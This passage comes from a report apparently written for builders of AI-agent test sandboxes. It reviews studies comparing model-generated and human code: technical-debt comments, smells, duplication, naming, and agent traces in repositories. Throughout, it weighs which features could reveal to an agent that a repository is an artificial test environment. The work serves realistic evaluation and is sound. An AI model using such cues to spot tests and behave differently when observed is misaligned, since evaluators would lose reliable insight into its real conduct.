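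Debt also tends to disappear in batches. The 1,691 removals in the table took place in 977 commits, and more than half of the removals were in just 194 of those commits. Gurov found a similar pattern for lines of code, where 45% of deletions removed a whole file. Two removals in one commit may reflect a single decision, so a study that treats every item as independent will overstate the certainty of its results. Removal rates also differ widely between projects. Gurov estimated that lines disappeared about 12 times as fast in some projects as in others.

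Only about 8% of the removals had a commit message that mentioned the debt, such as "Implement a TODO: Log receipt of an unexpected ACK". A history with a "resolve TODO" commit for every removed comment would therefore be unusual. Developers had told Maldonado and colleagues that they mostly remove debt comments while fixing bugs or adding features, but Zampetti and colleagues could link fewer than 5% of the commits to a bug fix. Vague commit messages may hide other bug fixes.

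### Obsolete TODO comments

Developers also forget to delete TODO comments. *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) calls a TODO obsolete if somebody has completed the task but left the comment in place. Here is an invented example.

```python
def vat_rate(invoice):
    # TODO: use the customer's own rate once we store it
    return invoice.customer.vat_rate
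```

The function already does what the comment describes. In a real case from Google's testing tool ClusterFuzz, a developer wrote a comment about removing a parameter called `include_strategies` after a refactoring. Somebody removed the parameter, but the comment stayed for more than a year, until the researchers reported it.

The invented comment is easy to recognise as obsolete, but the current code often isn't enough to tell whether a TODO is still needed. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to estimate whether a code change had completed a nearby TODO, using the comment, the change and its commit message. They reported 18 comments that the model had identified as obsolete to developers, who confirmed and removed nine. This shows that obsolete TODOs exist in maintained projects, but not how common they are, because the model had selected the candidates.

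Even in the training examples, it can be hard to judge whether a TODO has been completed. In one, a developer changed a program to forward all parameters to GitHub but left the comment "TODO: handle sort and other parameters" above the new line. The task is labeled as unfinished in the researchers' data, although the change may well have completed it.

A comment's task can also remain undone after the problem it describes has been fixed. Camel contains code that a developer copied from Spring, a framework for Java programs. According to the comment above it, Camel can drop the copy once the Spring team fixes a particular bug. Fixing Spring doesn't change Camel's repository, so the copy and the comment will stay until a Camel developer thinks to check for the fix and deletes them.

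The TODOs in a long-lived project should also be older than the median lifetimes suggest, because the short-lived ones are removed while the rest accumulate. Suppose a team writes ten a month, removes half of them after a month and never removes the others. After three years, the code will contain 185 TODOs with a median age of about a year and a half.

In a sandbox with several years of history, many TODOs should therefore date from early commits, and a few should describe work already finished or conditions already met. These comments also have to fit the order of events. A TODO that waits for Java 6 is believable in a project that now requires Java 8 if a developer wrote it before the upgrade, but not if somebody added it last month.

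## Freshly generated code compared with human code

A sandbox that a model writes in one session has no such history. Several research groups have tested whether the code itself also differs by giving models programming tasks that people had already solved. The models' code was usually shorter and more regular than the human code, although a model from 2026 wrote functions nearly as long as the human ones. Commented-out code and TODO comments seem to be rare in generated code, but older models often left in unused parameters and debugging output.

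### Functions written from the same description

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human functions from about 34,000 GitHub repositories with versions written by three models for each language. The functions were in Python, Java and C. The models received each function's name, parameters and docstring, a short description of what the function does. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder were used for all three languages. The third model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B, a newer OpenAI model that anyone can download, for C.

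Every human function has a model-written counterpart for the same task, so the differences can't come from the models having easier tasks. The table gives the average for human functions and the combined average for the three models. Line counts exclude blank lines and comments.

| Language | Author | Lines per function | Cyclomatic complexity | Deepest nesting | Distinct tokens in all code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
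| Python | Human | 12.76 | 4.02 | 1.25 | 70,542 |
| Python | Models | 6.56 | 2.47 | 0.86 | 62,060 |
| Java | Human | 14.09 | 3.68 | 1.08 | 57,356 |
| Java | Models | 7.80 | 2.22 | 0.75 | 50,325 |
| C | Human | 26.41 | 5.97 | 1.13 | 60,120 |
| C | Models | 11.36 | 3.29 | 0.85 | 51,388 |

The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, and less than half as long in C. They also had about half as many branches. The human Python functions averaged three branching points (cyclomatic complexity minus one), and the models' versions averaged one and a half. Human functions varied about three times as much in length, so a codebase written by these models would have few very long functions even if its average function length matched that of human code.

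Improta and colleagues suggest that the missing lines would have handled errors, unusual inputs and configuration. This is plausible, but they didn't test it and had no practical way to check whether the generated functions worked. The models also had much less information than the human authors. The average description was only 25 to 39 tokens long, and a model can't handle a special case that nobody has mentioned. Many of the human functions had probably also been revised several times, whereas the models wrote first drafts. An evaluator who describes a sandbox's requirements in detail might therefore get longer functions from the same models.

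The models used 85% to 88% as many distinct tokens as the human programmers, but they also wrote about half as much code. Improta and colleagues take the smaller number of distinct tokens as a sign that models reuse the same tokens more often. The figures don't show this, because shorter code normally contains fewer distinct tokens.

### How predictable the code is

Cross-entropy is a better test of repetition. It measures how hard each token is to predict, on average, and Hindle and colleagues calculated it with a simple next-token predictor. A cross-entropy of 5 bits per token is equivalent to a choice among 2⁵, or 32, equally likely tokens, while 1 bit is equivalent to a choice between two.

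Improta and colleagues removed comments from the code, then trained a separate predictor for each author, treating all the human programmers as one author. They trained each predictor on 90% of the author's code and tested it on predicting the tokens in the remaining 10%, usually from the five tokens before each one.

Cross-entropy did not clearly separate human code from model code. Human Python code had a cross-entropy of 5.06 bits, above DeepSeek-Coder's 4.31 but below GPT-3.5's 5.26. In C, Qwen2.5-Coder's code was almost the same as human code, at 4.59 bits compared with 4.61. Java was the only language in which all three models' code was more predictable than human code.

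Names cause much of this uncertainty, since a programmer can call a variable almost anything. The researchers therefore repeated the test after replacing every name and fixed value with a label for its role. A line from an invoice program would change roughly like this:

```
total += line.quantity * line.unit_price
VARIABLE += VARIABLE.ATTRIBUTE * VARIABLE.ATTRIBUTE
```

Human code was the least predictable in all three languages when names were masked. In Python, it had about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder. GPT-3.5 chose varied names, but the structure of its code was more regular than that of human code.

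The difference is small, equivalent to a choice among about 1.9 equally likely tokens for human code and 1.7 or 1.8 for model-generated code. A program could measure the difference over thousands of functions, but a reader is unlikely to notice it in one file.

The comparison is also biased towards finding more variety in human code, because the human Python code came from 12,632 repositories and each generated set came from one model. Code is easier to predict from other code in the same project, so one team's repository should be more regular than this mixture. The study doesn't show that such a repository would be less regular than a generated one.

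The researchers also tested each predictor on code from the other sources. In Python, the predictors trained on a model's code were as uncertain about human code as if choosing among 88 or 89 tokens, compared with about 33 for the predictor trained on human code. In every language tested, each of the three models' code was more similar to the other models' code than to human code. Using several of these models to write different parts of a sandbox would therefore add less variety than using several people.

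### Unused parameters and debugging output

Improta and colleagues also ran static analysis on every function, with Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C. They sorted the warnings into six categories, such as faulty assignments, poor error checking and badly organised classes. These tools are often wrong, but the mix of warnings still differed clearly between authors.

The models left many more parameters unused than humans did. The table gives the number of warnings about them per 1,000 functions, calculated from the study's counts. The OpenAI model is GPT-3.5 for Python and gpt-oss-20B for C.

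| Language | Human | OpenAI model | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 95 | 116 | 748 | 392 |
| C | 62 | 80 | 189 | 312 |

In real projects, an unused parameter like `legacy_mode` in the invoice function may be left over from an earlier version. The models left parameters unused because they had to accept every parameter of the human function but wrote a shorter function that didn't need them all. The two cases look much the same unless a reader checks the code's history. A model that chooses its own parameters might leave fewer unused.

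Debugging output was the other common leftover. In the Java code, a security scanner found 1,948 cases of active debugging code in the human functions, about 5,700 in GPT-3.5's and 17,533 in DeepSeek-Coder's. DeepSeek-Coder also hardcoded passwords or similar secrets more than six times as often as the human programmers. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study that covered only Python and Java, also reported unused constructs and hardcoded debugging.

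Human Java code had more warnings than generated code about complicated methods and about objects created inside loops. In human Python code, 47% of all warnings came from a single rule, which forbids code outside a class from using the class's names that begin with an underscore. Many of these warnings may be false alarms, because the researchers analysed each function on its own. A method that properly used its own class's `_total` could therefore be flagged.

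With that one rule included, Pylint reported more than twice as many warnings for human Python code as for GPT-3.5's, but without it, the human code had about 60 warnings per 1,000 lines and GPT-3.5's had about 90. The models also differed widely from one another. In Java, 27% of Qwen2.5-Coder's functions had at least one warning, compared with 34% of the human functions and 70% of DeepSeek-Coder's.

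Complexity was a poor guide to the number of warnings. Among human Java functions, adjusting for length reduced the correlation between the two from 0.49 to 0.13. Adding branches to generated functions would therefore bring their complexity closer to that of human functions, but would not necessarily give them the same kinds of problems.

The study provides little evidence on naming, formatting or documentation, because the researchers excluded style rules. They also tested functions one at a time, so they couldn't measure clones, conflicting conventions or unused files.

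### Smells depend on the comparison

Two studies of code smells seem to reach opposite results. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) tested four models from 2021 to 2023 (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Falcon-7B and Codex) on 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The human solutions averaged 19.4 rule violations each, while the models' solutions averaged 31.7, or 63% more.

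Indentation accounts for most of that increase, with 11.1 violations per human solution and 20.7 per generated one. As with the Checkstyle results described earlier, these warnings may only mean that the code follows another style. A second rule flagged about one unused class per generated solution and none in the human ones. The difference is odd because few tasks needed more than one class, and a lone class normally has no other code to use it. Without these two rules, the increase is about 20%.

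The models produced slightly less dead code than the human authors. The only dead code the tools found was unused imports, with 66 per 1,000 generated solutions and 86 per 1,000 human ones. The tools also checked for unused parameters but found none. Paul and colleagues gave the models only a description of the task, so this fits the idea that fixed parameter lists caused the unused parameters in Improta and colleagues' data. Small textbook exercises also offer less opportunity for unused parameters.

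In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared generated code with ordinary GitHub code. They ran SonarQube on about 450,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection developers often use to train code models. They also had DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and MagiCoder each write 1,000 functions from descriptions in the same collection. These rates per 1,000 functions are calculated from their counts.

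| Smell | Human functions | Generated functions |
|---|---|---|
| Names that break conventions | 296 | 108 |
| High cognitive complexity | 75 | 10 |
| Too many parameters | 29 | 11 |
| Commented-out code | 23 | Not listed |
| `if` statements that could be merged | 19 | 12 |
| Empty blocks | 5 | 2 |
| Variables assigned to themselves | 1 | 5 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that generated code contains many smells, but by their counts most kinds were less frequent in the generated code than in the human code. The main exception is self-assigned variables, and CodeLlama wrote 15 of the 16 cases.

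The two studies probably reached different results because they compared generated code with different kinds of human code. Textbook solutions and highly rated forum answers are short examples written for others to read, while GitHub functions come from working projects. Generated code may well have more smells than the short examples and fewer than the GitHub functions. This explanation is not certain, because the studies also used different languages and tools. GitHub code is the more relevant standard for a sandbox that imitates a production repository.

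### Where the smells come from

Models learn from human code, so they might pick up its smells. Paul and colleagues cite Siddiq and colleagues, who found that the most frequent smells in three training datasets were also the most frequent in generated code. Paul and colleagues also report a nearly perfect correlation between how often each kind of smell appears in human and in generated solutions, but layout problems far outnumbered every other kind in both groups, and one such extreme value can produce a high correlation by itself.

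An experiment by Xue and colleagues is more convincing. They built a tool that uses a language model to rewrite functions to remove smells, and it removed 91.6% of the smells in the Python collection. After further training on the cleaned code, DeepSeek-V2 produced 79.6% fewer smells than before and Qwen-Coder 83.1% fewer. The number of smells in generated code therefore depends partly on the training data a model's developers choose, and could change from one model version to the next.

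Developers of coding models have a reason to prefer clean training data. In a small survey by Xue and colleagues, ten experienced programmers accepted 83% of the smell-free examples unchanged but wanted to rework 77% of the examples with smells. Training models to match these preferences would make generated code tidier and less like the average GitHub function.

Tidying real code before using it in a test can change what the program does, and so change the agent's task. In the same experiment, the tool removed 96.8% of the smells from a set of 50 repositories, but only 91.3% of the rewritten code was still correct when the researchers tested it.

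### Newer models

Most of the generators in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and there are signs that newer models write code closer in size to human code. On 2,000 of the Python and Java tasks, gpt-oss-20B wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks.

| Language | Claude's length compared with human code | Human functions with a warning | Claude's functions with a warning |
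|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 98.7% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Java | 94.9% | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| C | 78.7% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Claude's functions triggered 933 warnings and the human functions 947. The kinds of warning were also similar, and Claude's code lacked the excess repetitive scaffolding that some older models had produced. This is the study's most important result for a sandbox builder, because several of the differences measured on older models are smaller or absent with Claude.

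However, the test was small, and the researchers chose tasks on which at least two of the older models had triggered three or more warnings. Longer answers trigger more warnings, so these may be tasks on which any model tends to write more. The researchers also reported no predictability results for Claude, which leaves open whether its code still has more regular structures than human code once the names are masked.

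*MultiAIGCD* (Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 800 programming-contest problems in Python, Java and Go. Human solutions were again longer on average and included more extreme cases. Most models put their code in at least one function, whereas some people used none and others used several. Contest entries don't represent production code well, though, because nobody has to maintain them.

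The same researchers trained detectors to tell human and generated code apart. One detector reached F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the language, when the models had written solutions from scratch. Its scores fell to between 0.72 and 0.82 when the models had repaired a faulty human solution. Code that starts from human work apparently keeps some human characteristics, which is an argument for building a sandbox from a real repository rather than generating one.

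These scores don't show that an agent would notice the difference. The detector had learned from thousands of labelled examples, and it could still fail on languages it wasn't trained on. It scored just 0.07 on Go after training only on Java and Python.

### TODO comments and commented-out code

A brief search found no study that set out to count TODO or FIXME comments in code generated from scratch. Many comparisons can't provide a count even indirectly. For example, Demirok and colleagues told the models to leave out comments, and Improta and colleagues removed comments unrelated to a function's purpose. *TODO* (2026) examines 81 comments that developers, not models, wrote to admit debt in connection with AI-generated code.

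The best available clue to how often generated code contains TODO comments is the Java data from Paul and colleagues. They counted TODO comments as one sign of incomplete code, along with missing default branches, empty error handlers and other empty blocks. The generated code averaged about 13 such signs per 1,000 solutions. Nearly 12 of these were missing default branches and empty error handlers, so at most 1.5 were TODO comments. A sandbox made of 200 such solutions would probably have no TODO comments.

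The human solutions had no TODO comments, so the data can't show that models write fewer than people do. Textbook authors have no reason to publish an unfinished answer. A model given a small, complete task also has nothing to postpone, because it can finish the work immediately. It might behave differently when building a large application with features it can't complete in one session.

The evidence on commented-out code is slightly better. At the rate that Xue and colleagues found in human functions, their 3,000 generated functions should have contained about 70 cases. The table of smells in generated code includes a smell that occurred only once but has no entry for commented-out code, so the models probably produced little or none. This makes sense, since a freshly written function has no earlier version to keep.

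Dead code is also missing from that table, but its absence means little. SonarQube found only about one case per 1,000 human functions, so at that rate a sample of this size would typically contain three.

### Unused files in projects built by agents

An agent that builds a whole project can leave much larger pieces of unused code. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to write programs for evaluating 20 AI agents. All the versions below used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last is EvalAgent, the researchers' own system, which gives the assistant detailed instructions and templates.

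| Approach | Average lines of code | Projects with test files that never ran |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 694 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Code with the agent's source code | 1,068 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Code with source code and records of the agent's runs | 844 | 12 of 20 |
| The same, but planning first | 1,902 | 15 of 20 |
| EvalAgent | 289 | 0 of 20 |

The version that planned first left 29 unused files, including 11 report generators that nothing called. Its plans averaged 584 lines and often described more than the code implemented. In the plan for a career-advice agent, experts would rate answers from 1 to 5, but the finished program only checked for certain keywords. In an older project, a reader might take such a mismatch for outdated documentation.

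Some of these files would look normal in an ordinary repository. Developers usually run tests separately from the main program, so a test file isn't dead code just because the program never calls it. An unused report generator is more clearly dead code. The rate of 19 in 20 may not apply to a billing program or a website, because evaluation programs are a narrow category and Zhou and colleagues were promoting their own system.

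Dead code in human projects often arises the way these files did. Most dead methods in Caivano and colleagues' Java programs had never been used either. The agents' dead code differs mainly in scale, because they left entire files after a single session. An evaluator who generates a sandbox this way may end up with too much dead code, and all of it will be the same age.

### Debt that takes time to develop

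A generated sandbox is likely to lack several kinds of debt, such as obsolete TODOs, duplicated code whose copies have diverged, and naming styles that changed with the team. A model that writes everything in one session has little reason to produce these unless asked. The studies did not measure such debt, so this is an inference from how it arises in human projects.

Workarounds are a partial exception. An agent that runs its code while building a sandbox can encounter a real fault in a library and work around it. That workaround would come with a version number and an error that a reader could check. A model that writes the files without running them has to invent the version number and the error.

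Newer models are unlikely to close these gaps the way Claude Opus 4.8 nearly closed the gap in length. A more capable model can write longer functions and handle more errors, but it still starts with an empty repository. If it also completes tasks more reliably, it will have even fewer reasons to leave a TODO.

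## Model-written code in real projects

In the laboratory comparisons, researchers analysed whatever the model wrote. In a real project, a developer decides which code to keep, often edits it, and fits it into files that other people wrote. The resulting code is structured very much like human code, and in one large comparison it contained fewer copied lines. Real repositories now contain so much of this code that human code from 2015 is no longer a safe template for every sandbox.

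### AI-written code next to older human code

Researchers first have to find model-written code, most of which has no label. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for code comments containing phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using Copilot". They used fixed rules, a language model and some manual checking to discard comments that didn't refer to model-written code, such as those about text a model had written, which left 19,816 files.

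Many of these files also contained human-written code, so the researchers worked out which part each comment described. A comment directly above a function usually refers to that function, and one at the top of a file usually refers to everything below it. They checked 100 functions and 100 files by hand and judged that 87 of the functions and 98 of the files had been identified correctly.

For each AI-written piece, they then looked for up to two pieces of human code from the same repository, in the same language, and from before the first commit with visible AI use. They preferred code from nearby folders and code within 20% of the same length. Comparing code from the same project is an advantage over the laboratory studies, because the team's habits and the program's subject affect both the AI and human code.

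The researchers calculated 77 measures of the code and found mostly small differences in structure. They used Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the data, and by convention a value of 0.2 is small. Among the measures of class organisation, the largest difference they highlighted was 0.22, for the number of layers of other classes a C++ class builds on.

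Matching the code by length makes part of this result inevitable, since code of similar length tends to have a similar number of branches. Mao and colleagues could hardly have found the gap in length and branching that Improta and colleagues measured in older models. The result shows that AI-written code resembles human code of the same size, but not that models write functions of the usual size for developers.

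The AI-written files also had a higher share of comments. The search exaggerates this difference because it could find only code with at least one comment. The finding is still plausible, since models often explain their code in comments. The table shows the results for duplicated and unused code.

| Measure | AI-written code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 14.29% | 27.57% |
| Lines duplicated in another file | 13.22% | 26.62% |
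| Clones per file | 0.504 | 0.448 |
| Static analysis alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| Share of alerts about unused or ineffective code | 44.6% | 51.0% |

The human code had almost twice the share of duplicated lines as the AI-written code, nearly all because of copies in other files. The researchers worried that choosing two human pieces for each AI-written piece had created extra duplicates, so they repeated the count with one human piece each and still found more duplication in the human code. Their concern suggests that they searched for copies only among the files they had selected. If so, they would have missed an AI-written function that repeats a human one elsewhere in the project, and neither percentage is the rate for a whole repository.

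The alerts come from CodeQL, a static analysis tool that mainly looks for security flaws and other defects. In both groups, the two most common kinds of alert were for dead code and for values that a program stores but never uses. Multiplying the last two rows of the table gives about 4.5 such alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 6.9 per 1,000 lines of human code. This is the opposite of Improta and colleagues' result for unused parameters, probably because a developer working with a model can delete unneeded parameters.

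Developers also changed the affected files more often in the 30 and 90 days after a commit with AI-written code than after the matched human commits. On average, 28 days passed before a second developer changed the AI-written code, compared with 11 for the human code. Some of the extra changes may reflect busier periods, because the researchers took the human code from periods when the project's size was fairly steady and did not restrict the AI-written code in the same way.

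### What AI commits add and remove

Coding assistants often leave a trace in the version history, such as an author address belonging to the tool or a line naming it as co-author. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched for these traces in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They analysed 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories. Claude and GitHub Copilot accounted for 85% of the commits, and Cursor, Gemini and Devin for the rest.

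They checked the changed files before and after each commit, using Pylint for Python, a similar tool called ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and a security scanner for all three. They counted an issue as introduced if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed, and as fixed if it was present before the commit and absent afterwards.

The AI commits introduced 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, but those that did averaged 17.5 each. Unused variables, parameters and imports made up at least 14% of the total. The most common single smell was code that catches every error regardless of its cause. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a block that tried to load a data file and silently ignored any failure, and somebody fixed it within hours.

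The same commits fixed 439,817 smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. The counting method probably favours fixes, because a smell also counts as fixed when a commit deletes or rewrites the code around it, while a new smell counts only if it is on a changed line. But the count excluded commits that only deleted code, which would have added more fixes. Since the difference is less than 2%, it is safest to conclude that AI commits removed about as many smells as they added. They did, however, introduce more security issues and more errors that could make a program fail than they fixed.

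These figures don't show whether AI commits are better or worse than human ones. Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to find commits that are certainly human.

They also checked which issues were still present in the latest version of each repository. Overall, 22.7% were.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
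|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues still in the code is about the same in the newest and oldest groups, which suggests that most issues disappear quickly or not at all. If they disappeared at a steady rate, the oldest group would have the smallest share left. Claude, for example, added an unused variable to the document tool Stirling-PDF, and a maintainer removed it the next day. A network request that Devin wrote without a time limit in December 2024 was still in the code when the researchers checked.

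Tufano and colleagues found a very different result for human code, where 74% to 87% of smells were never removed, but they studied large structural problems such as God classes. Most of the AI issues were small warnings that a developer can fix in a minute. Liu and colleagues also scanned side branches, separate versions of the code that a team may later merge or abandon, so some of the issues may never have reached the main version. In a sample they checked by hand, 86% of the issues were real and 85% of the survival labels were correct.

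### Rewriting functions that already exist

A model can also repeat code without copying its text. Suppose a billing program contains the first function below, and an agent working on refunds adds the second.

```python
# money.py
def round_cents(amount):
    return round(amount, 2)

# refunds.py, added by an agent
def to_two_decimals(value: float) -> float:
    """Round a value to two decimal places."""
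    return float(f"{value:.2f}")
```

The functions give the same result for ordinary numbers but share almost no text, so they are Type 4 clones. Mao and colleagues used jscpd, which wouldn't match them.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this kind of repetition in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents. They used a model to convert every function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the function does. They then compared each new function with all the functions already in the repository, and scored the pull request by its single closest match:

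redundancy = max over new functions *f* and existing functions *g* of cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*))

Here **v** is a function's vector and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If a request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, its redundancy is 0.9. The researchers tried to exclude functions that a developer had only moved or renamed.

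The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for human developers. This supports the idea that agents often write a new function when they could have used an existing one. But agents would also score higher if they simply added more functions per pull request, because a request with ten new functions has ten chances of a close match. A close match can also be harmless, as when two functions read different settings in the same way. The scores also come from only one repository, crewAI, which the researchers chose because it had the most pull requests in their dataset.

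The two studies of duplication can both be right. jscpd can find the duplicates that developers create by copying and adapting a file, but it probably can't find the one an agent creates by writing from scratch a helper function that already exists. The studies also covered different tools. Most of the labelled code that Mao and colleagues studied came from general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, while all of the AI pull requests in Huang and colleagues' data came from agents. An evaluator who uses only jscpd to compare a sandbox with a real repository could get matching figures even if the sandbox has far more reimplemented helpers.

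Human reviewers don't seem to mind the repetition. In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, they wrote slightly more neutral or positive comments about agents' requests than about human ones. The researchers suspect that reviewers check whether the code works and overlook the repetition, although a comment's tone is weak evidence of what the reviewer noticed.

### TODO comments about AI code

Some developers admit in a comment that they don't trust or understand code from a model. For their paper *TODO*, Mujahid and Imran collected 6,540 distinct comments from Python and JavaScript files on GitHub that mention a model or AI tool. Of these, 96 also contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. After reading those 96, they discarded 15 that didn't refer to actual AI use or didn't admit any debt, which left 81.

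In 34 of the 81 comments, the developer was unsure about the code or postponed checking it. One wrote "TODO: Copilot suggested this function (I have no clue what the regex is doing)". A regex is a pattern for searching text. In another 22, the developer blamed the model for a problem, as in "TODO: Does not work. It's just generated from ChatGPT". In 19, the AI had helped reduce technical debt, for example by suggesting a better design or drafting tests. The AI's role in the other six was unclear.

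Testing was the subject of 17 of the 81 comments (21%), as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". In Maldonado and colleagues' data on ordinary debt comments, about 2% concerned testing. Design debt was less common than usual, at 41%.

The 81 comments are 1.2% of the collection, but this isn't the rate of TODOs in AI-written code. A comment had to mention both the model and the debt, so an ordinary "TODO: handle refunds" inside a generated function didn't count. The researchers had also removed duplicates, so a plain label such as "generated by ChatGPT" counted once even though thousands of files may share it. Comments that mention both the model and the debt are real but rare, and a sandbox with five of them would be more unusual than one with none.

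Coding agents also write TODOs. Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents*, studied 525 debt comments that agents had written in real pull requests. Most concerned unfinished requirements or design problems, as human debt comments do. The agents' comments were slightly more technically detailed but, like human ones, often described a problem without explaining how to solve it. Some subjects were more typical of agents, including infrastructure, dependencies and how to interpret the user's instructions.

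These comments qualify the laboratory finding that models wrote almost no TODOs. An agent in a real project may need access to a server or a decision from the user, so it has more reason to leave a note. But the 525 comments don't show how often agents do this, because the study started with the comments rather than a fixed amount of code.

### Why the laboratory results differ

Liu and colleagues cite a study in which developers kept 52% of AI suggestions after review. The rejected suggestions probably included more of the bad code, which a laboratory sample would still contain. Developers also choose which tasks to give a model. In Mao and colleagues' data, commits with AI-written code changed fewer files and lines than human commits, which suggests that developers mostly used AI for small additions.

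This pattern may already be out of date. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, found that commits written with the help of coding agents were larger than those by human developers alone. This is likely because an agent can change many files at once, while a person who asks ChatGPT for help pastes in one function.

Developers may also edit the code before they commit it. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh. In that survey, 89.8% said they regularly verify AI-written code, and 78.1% reported reviewing it manually. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and verifying code doesn't always mean changing it. But even occasional corrections would remove some of the unused parameters and debugging output that older models left behind.

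The surrounding code probably also has an effect. Unlike the models in Improta and colleagues' experiment, an agent in a repository can read neighbouring files, follow their conventions and see how the rest of the program handles errors. None of the studies tested this separately, so nobody knows how much of the similarity comes from the surrounding code and how much from human editing.

The studies also differ in how they find AI-written code. Mao and colleagues depend on developers who mention the model in a comment, and Liu and colleagues depend on developers who leave the tool's name in the version history. Developers who disclose AI use may be unusually careful, which would make their code better than average, or they may add a label because they are unsure about the code, which would have the opposite effect. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Where Are Large Language Models for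 Code Generation on GitHub?* that only about 4% of the labels included the prompt and 4% indicated whether a person had changed the code.

The human sample may also include undisclosed AI-written code. Mao and colleagues chose code from before the first visible AI use in each repository, but a developer may have accepted Copilot's suggestions for months before anyone mentioned it. This would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to avoid this by using only human commits from before 2021. They will return each repository to its state before a past fix and ask an agent to solve the same problem. That should give a cleaner comparison, but they have not yet published results.

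### How real repositories have changed

A 2021 cut-off makes sense for finding human code, but the code it selects represents current code poorly. Yu and colleagues found that, as recently as May 2024, labelled AI code made up a median of only 1% to 3% of the lines in the projects that contained it, depending on the language. These projects were mostly small and obscure, with a median of no more than one star.

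Agents have since spread quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had traces of agents in October 2025. *Agentic Much?* gives a later estimate of 22% to 29%. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), by the same group of researchers, examines 12,794 projects created after August 2025. It estimates that 72% to 76% of these used agents, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects.

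AI had contributed to more than a fifth of the commits in 42% of the new projects with agent-related files, and some projects are almost entirely AI-written. Liu and colleagues describe a compiler published by Anthropic to which Claude contributed 3,957 commits and nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks.

These figures apply to fairly active projects, since Robbes and colleagues required at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI development, whose developers are especially likely to use agents. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, studied a broader sample of repositories created in September 2025. Only 0.8% to 6.1% of them, depending on the language, mentioned an AI tool in their commit messages. Searching commit messages for five tool names misses a lot of AI use, but small personal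 repositories probably also contain less of it. Company code is harder to measure. According to Liu and colleagues, Google and Microsoft both said in 2025 that AI wrote over 20% of their new code.

Naming in public code has changed too. Tamura and Tsugawa studied the names of functions, parameters and variables in repositories created between 2015 and 2025. Names varied less from project to project in the most recent years, and in several languages this variation fell markedly around 2023 and 2024. Repositories that mentioned AI tools tended to use longer names. *code_transformed* (2025) reports that single-letter variable names and names ending in a digit became steadily less common, and that most of the models it tested also avoid them.

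Neither study proves that AI caused the change, since formatters, linters and shared templates could have similar effects. Local habits also persist. In five of the six languages that Tamura and Tsugawa studied, developers with closer ties on GitHub still chose more similar names.

The files around the code have changed more visibly. In Robbes and colleagues' data, 48% of new projects contained files with settings or instructions for coding agents, compared with 12% of older ones. New projects also had fewer commits for their size. The median new project had about 38,000 lines and 232 commits, while the median older project had about 30,000 lines and 610 commits.

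### What this means for a sandbox

Suppose an evaluator builds a billing program whose first commit is dated January 2026, but models it on projects from 2015. It has variables called `tmp2`, several copied files and hundreds of small commits, but no sign that anyone used an AI tool. Even if each feature accurately copied real code, the repository would be unusual for its date. Robbes and colleagues estimate that only 24% to 28% of active new projects have no agent use.

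Like a missing God class, a lack of AI traces is on its own limited evidence of a test. It would be at most about four times as likely in a sandbox as in a real new project. The ratio would be lower for small projects and for teams that keep agent files out of the repository. It would be much lower for a sandbox that imitates an older project, since about 70% of real older projects show no agent use either.

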